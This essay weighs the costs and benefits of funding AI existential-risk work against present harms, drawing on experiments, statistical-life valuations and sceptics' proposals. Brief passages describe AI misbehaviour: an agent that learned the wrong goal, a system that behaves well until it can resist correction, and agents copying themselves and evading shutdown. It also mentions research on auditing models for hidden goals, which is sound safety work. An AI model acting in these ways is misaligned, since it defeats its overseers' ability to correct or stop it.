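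Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various dangers.

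Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried much more about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. In the ABC poll of October 2026, hacking and lost jobs also ranked far ahead of extinction. So the simple version of the charge, that frightening people about distant dangers distracts them from nearer ones, seems wrong.

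The experiments don't settle the question about money. Participants can give two dangers the highest possible rating, but a foundation has a limited budget. If a foundation with $100 million moves $30 million from research on biased hiring software to research on AI takeover, work on a present harm loses $30 million, even if the public worries about both as much as before. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing months of news coverage, and the participants were not the legislators or grantmakers who decide what gets funded.

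The budgets are mixed evidence on whether AI-risk funding takes money from present problems. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received about a third. It says it is also substantially increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has announced more funding for jobs and the economy than for its first round of resilience grants. Neither organisation has visibly cut its work on present problems to pay for AI risk. But present problems might have received more if the donors had never heard of AI risk, and nobody can observe whether they would have.

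Lawmakers' time is harder to expand than a rich donor's budget. The charge of distraction is most plausible here, because a committee that spends a month on a bill to ban superintelligence cannot spend that month on one about facial recognition. But some measures would serve both purposes. An independent regulator with the power to inspect AI companies could examine a biased hiring system as well as an agent that had escaped its makers' control.

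## Which spending on AI risk could a sceptic support?

A sceptic who gives no weight to future people can still ask whether AI-risk funding is a good way to protect people alive now. Governments answer this kind of question about safer roads and cleaner air by using the value of a statistical life, the sum they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. American agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. If workers want $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them receive $10 million in total for one expected death, which is close to the agencies' figures.

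If the $1 billion programme from the first section lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, its value to the United States is:

330 million people × $10 million × 0.01% = $330 billion

The benefit is 330 times the cost, even without counting foreigners or future people. To break even, the programme only has to save 100 Americans on average, which means lowering the risk by about 3 in 10 million. It costs about $3 per American, which is what someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk should pay to avoid a risk of 3 in 10 million.

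With a threshold that low, the dispute about future people matters much less than whether anyone can show that a programme reduces the risk by even 3 in 10 million. A road authority also has to save 100 lives to justify spending $1 billion, but it can estimate how many it saved by comparing accidents at the junctions it rebuilt with accidents at similar ones it left alone.

### A $400 billion list

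Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to a list of measures in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and take most of their estimates from Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, these estimates imply that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

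They think the American government could lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade for less than $400 billion, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at only $7 million, and assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit ten years later, discounted at 7 per cent a year. Even on these assumptions, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

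The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and admit that they do not fully defend it. A sceptic who thinks the right figure is one in 2,000 would conclude that the measures cost more than they are worth.

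About $299 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs would go to defence against disease, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000.

A sceptic can also justify the disease measures without forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. A sceptic can check this argument against history, which is impossible for the AI measures on the list.

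### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income should go to AI risk alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of them. His model treats the country as one person who divides income between consumption and safety. The main assumptions in his March 2025 draft are:

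- Without any spending, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction at the end of ten years.
- Unlimited money could remove only half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, and future generations are worth nothing.

In Jones's model, the best level of spending on AI risk is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations, and zero in 33 per cent because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

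These results do not fit Jones's own figures. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to $134,000. Lowering a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, at $10 million a life, is worth about $33,000. The model's recommended spending is therefore four times what the protection is worth. The cause seems to be that the draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, the best amount to spend is zero on the main assumptions, and about 8 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is 5 per cent. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably much too high as well.

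In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still holds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considered. He also told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he can't give the exact right number. A government should want someone to redo the calculation before relying on it.

The corrected result does not rule out the $1 billion programme. Jones's assumptions imply that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in 8 million, less than half the reduction needed to break even. But he chose the effectiveness of spending for illustration, and his formula makes the first billion only slightly more productive than the thousandth. In a small field the first billion could be far more productive, since it would pay for the most promising work. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, more than 150 times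 the estimated total for private AI-safety grants in 2026, so evidence for one of these budgets is of little use in judging the other.

### Could any programme reach the threshold?

The share of the risk that a programme has to remove to justify its cost depends on how large the risk is and when it arrives. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which are mostly far lower than Ord's. The table uses the tournament's forecasts of extinction by AI to show what share of that risk $1 billion would have to remove to save 100 Americans.

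| Extinction by | Superforecasters' estimate | Share to remove | AI experts' estimate | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 30% | 0.02% | 1/660 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1/1,000 | 1.1% | 1/36,000 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 1/12,500 | 3% | 1/99,000 |

The middle row suits a sceptic who counts only people alive today, because most current adults will be dead by 2100 whatever AI does. On the superforecasters' figures, the programme then has to remove a thousandth of the risk. No experiment could distinguish such a programme from one that removes none of the risk.

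A programme could also increase the risk. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much well-meant work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who has it, whether or not the system itself goes rogue. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, including those who want a weapon. Suppose a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it would lower the risk by 2 in 10 million, which is below the threshold.

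Nielsen's argument counts against research that makes AI more capable as a side effect, but hardly at all against vaccines or secure software. This is a good reason to look at what a programme would do before asking how much money it needs.

### Worth doing, but worth doing first?

A programme can pass a government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor who wants to help as many people as possible. At the break-even point, spending $1 billion saves, on average, about 2,400 of the world's 8 billion people, at more than $400,000 each. That is far less than the $10 million an American agency will pay to save an American, but about 100 times the cost of saving a child's life with malaria nets.

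Shulman and Thornley's list has the same difficulty. If its $400 billion budget lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least 5 million people worldwide on average, at up to $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, saving each person still costs about $16,000, or four times as much as with nets. Some items may be much cheaper than the average. The $10 billion of AI work would match nets if it lowered the risk by 0.05 points, but that would require a fortieth of the budget to produce half of the 0.1-point reduction.

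Advocates who put existential risk above every other cause therefore usually need to count future people, or else to estimate that both the risk and the effect of the money are high. This need grows as spending rises, because if the first billion pays for the best ideas, later donations pay for weaker ones and compare less well with nets.

Each measure also reduces the value of the others. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* gives the example of an engineered virus with a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people. An outbreak that large would have a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of a large outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that such an outbreak ends civilisation. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the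 other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

Martin and Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* that people should be willing to pay more to avert one catastrophe when others are also possible, because the other dangers make the future poorer and each remaining dollar more valuable. But whatever a country spends on averting one catastrophe leaves less income for averting the rest, so it may be wrong to avert all of them even when each would be worth averting on its own.

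Shulman and Thornley accept that their method does not justify everything longtermists want. It excludes refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, for example, because these would save hardly anyone alive today. They would let governments spend on refuges only as much as citizens think they are worth, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They also want longtermists to promise not to push governments beyond that limit, both out of respect for fellow citizens and because voters would reject a policy that imposed heavy costs on the living. This is a sensible way to act for future people, who cannot be consulted, because it lets living people decide how much to give up.

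### What each doubt leaves standing

Few doubts about AI-risk funding count against all of it.

| Reason for doubt | Spending it leaves standing | Example | Spending it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday scenarios are speculative | Measurement and incident reporting | A public register of harmful actions by AI agents | Programmes that help only if one particular scenario is right |
| Nobody could tell whether the work had succeeded | Work with early, checkable results | Tests of whether auditors can find a goal that researchers have hidden in a model | Work whose only visible result would be humanity's survival |
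| The people asking for money gain from alarm | Independent or public bodies | Government testers, and auditors whom AI companies do not choose | Paying a company to judge its own models |
| Future people have no claim on today's money | Protection against cyberattack and engineered disease | Checking waste water for new pathogens | Refuges for survivors |

Aviation offers a model for the first row. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, so investigators can learn from mistakes that did not end in a crash. A similar system for AI would be useful even to people who expect no catastrophe. For example, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face, the victim, what OpenAI's own agents had done in July 2026.

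Research on hidden goals shows that some alignment work can produce results within months. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. A funder can see from such a test which methods work, but not whether they would work on a system clever enough to resist them. A sceptic who distrusts Anthropic's motives would also want outsiders to repeat the test.

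The waste-water project would read the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common, so it could detect an unknown pathogen. Engineers can test it on ordinary influenza. If a public health agency ran it, the project would satisfy all four doubts in the table. Research on how to control a superintelligence would satisfy few of them, so a sceptic with several doubts might fund a great deal of protection against disease but very little of what most people mean by AI safety.

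### What prominent sceptics would pay for

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore p(doom) but spend much more on preparing for disasters. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they agree with effective altruists that society badly neglects catastrophic risks. They cite a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

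Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because the people who work in it seldom study disasters that spread from one system to another. Insurance also leaves some of the risk uncovered, since Lloyd's of London declines to cover severe state-backed attacks. Five years ago, Narayanan warned his Princeton students that a chain of failures could shut down most of the internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore think Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet deserves study, though they find it exaggerated.

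*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI makes existing dangers worse and that society should deal with those dangers directly instead of relying on companies to build well-behaved models. It calls for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source, and for research and reporting that would reduce uncertainty about AI. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, also supports collecting forecasts and advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

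AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, puts more weight on rights and democracy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) propose better methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, studies of how people use language models, and investigations of data centres, discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. Their research on elections in Germany and Switzerland found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates.

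Loi and colleagues also argue that investigating discrimination guards against the worst outcomes. Violations of rights could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat, and they consider this path to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI. This is a fair challenge to advocates who study only one path. But the argument, like the misaligned-AI scenario, depends on a chain of uncertain steps, and they offer no evidence on how likely each one is, so the case for investigating discrimination is stronger without it.

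The dangers Pinker takes seriously, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, would justify most of the same defences. In *Enlightenment Now* he supports taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, which is also on Shulman and Thornley's list. He has not said how much money any of this should get.

Other sceptics want tighter controls on AI companies. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames recent incidents on reckless experiments by companies that believe in superintelligence. He wants these companies to follow ordinary research safety rules, and favours outside intervention because he doubts they will do so on their own. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doomsaying argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would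 be unthinkable even if humanity survived. They expect the measures needed to be less novel and less sweeping than either side in the debate imagines.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brings together sceptics and members of the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They agree that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that companies should be open about their models and submit to independent audits, that governments need the capacity to track progress, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. People with very different estimates of the risk can support these measures, and most of them cost little compared with a year's spending on data centres.

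### Can governments wait for evidence?

Advocates object that measures worth taking anyway may miss the danger that worries them most. Vaccines and software repairs protect people from weapons, including those made with AI, but don't stop a company from training a system with the wrong goal. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran to the right. Seeking the coin and running to the right had produced the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not tell from the AI's perfect score which goal it had learned.

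A much more capable system with a reason to avoid correction might also behave well until it, or many systems like it, had enough power to resist. The evidence a sceptic is waiting for would then arrive too late to use. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) therefore rejects the idea that governments can label some risks speculative and put off dealing with them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

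The objection is strong against a sceptic who would fund only general resilience. It does not show that governments should take expensive measures now, because the same reasoning would justify them for any danger that might go unnoticed until disaster struck. Whether a country can wait depends on how long it would have between a clear warning and the disaster, and how long its response would take. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists had seen the hole over Antarctica. Some governments had taken cheaper steps earlier. The United States banned ozone-depleting gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole.

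Spending on measurement can provide earlier warning. Suppose that AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and that a timely warning would let governments prevent one such catastrophe in ten. If a $1 billion monitoring programme raises the chance of a timely warning by one percentage point, it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth $3.3 billion to Americans alone. All three figures are guesses, but the first is lower than the typical sceptic's 0.12 per cent in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, and the other two allow for frequent failure.

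Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. A government that prefers to wait could decide in advance which findings would make it do more, such as an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and evading shutdown. It would also need to give a regulator the legal power to stop training runs before any such finding, because a legislature may take years to pass that law and the warning might come only months before a disaster.
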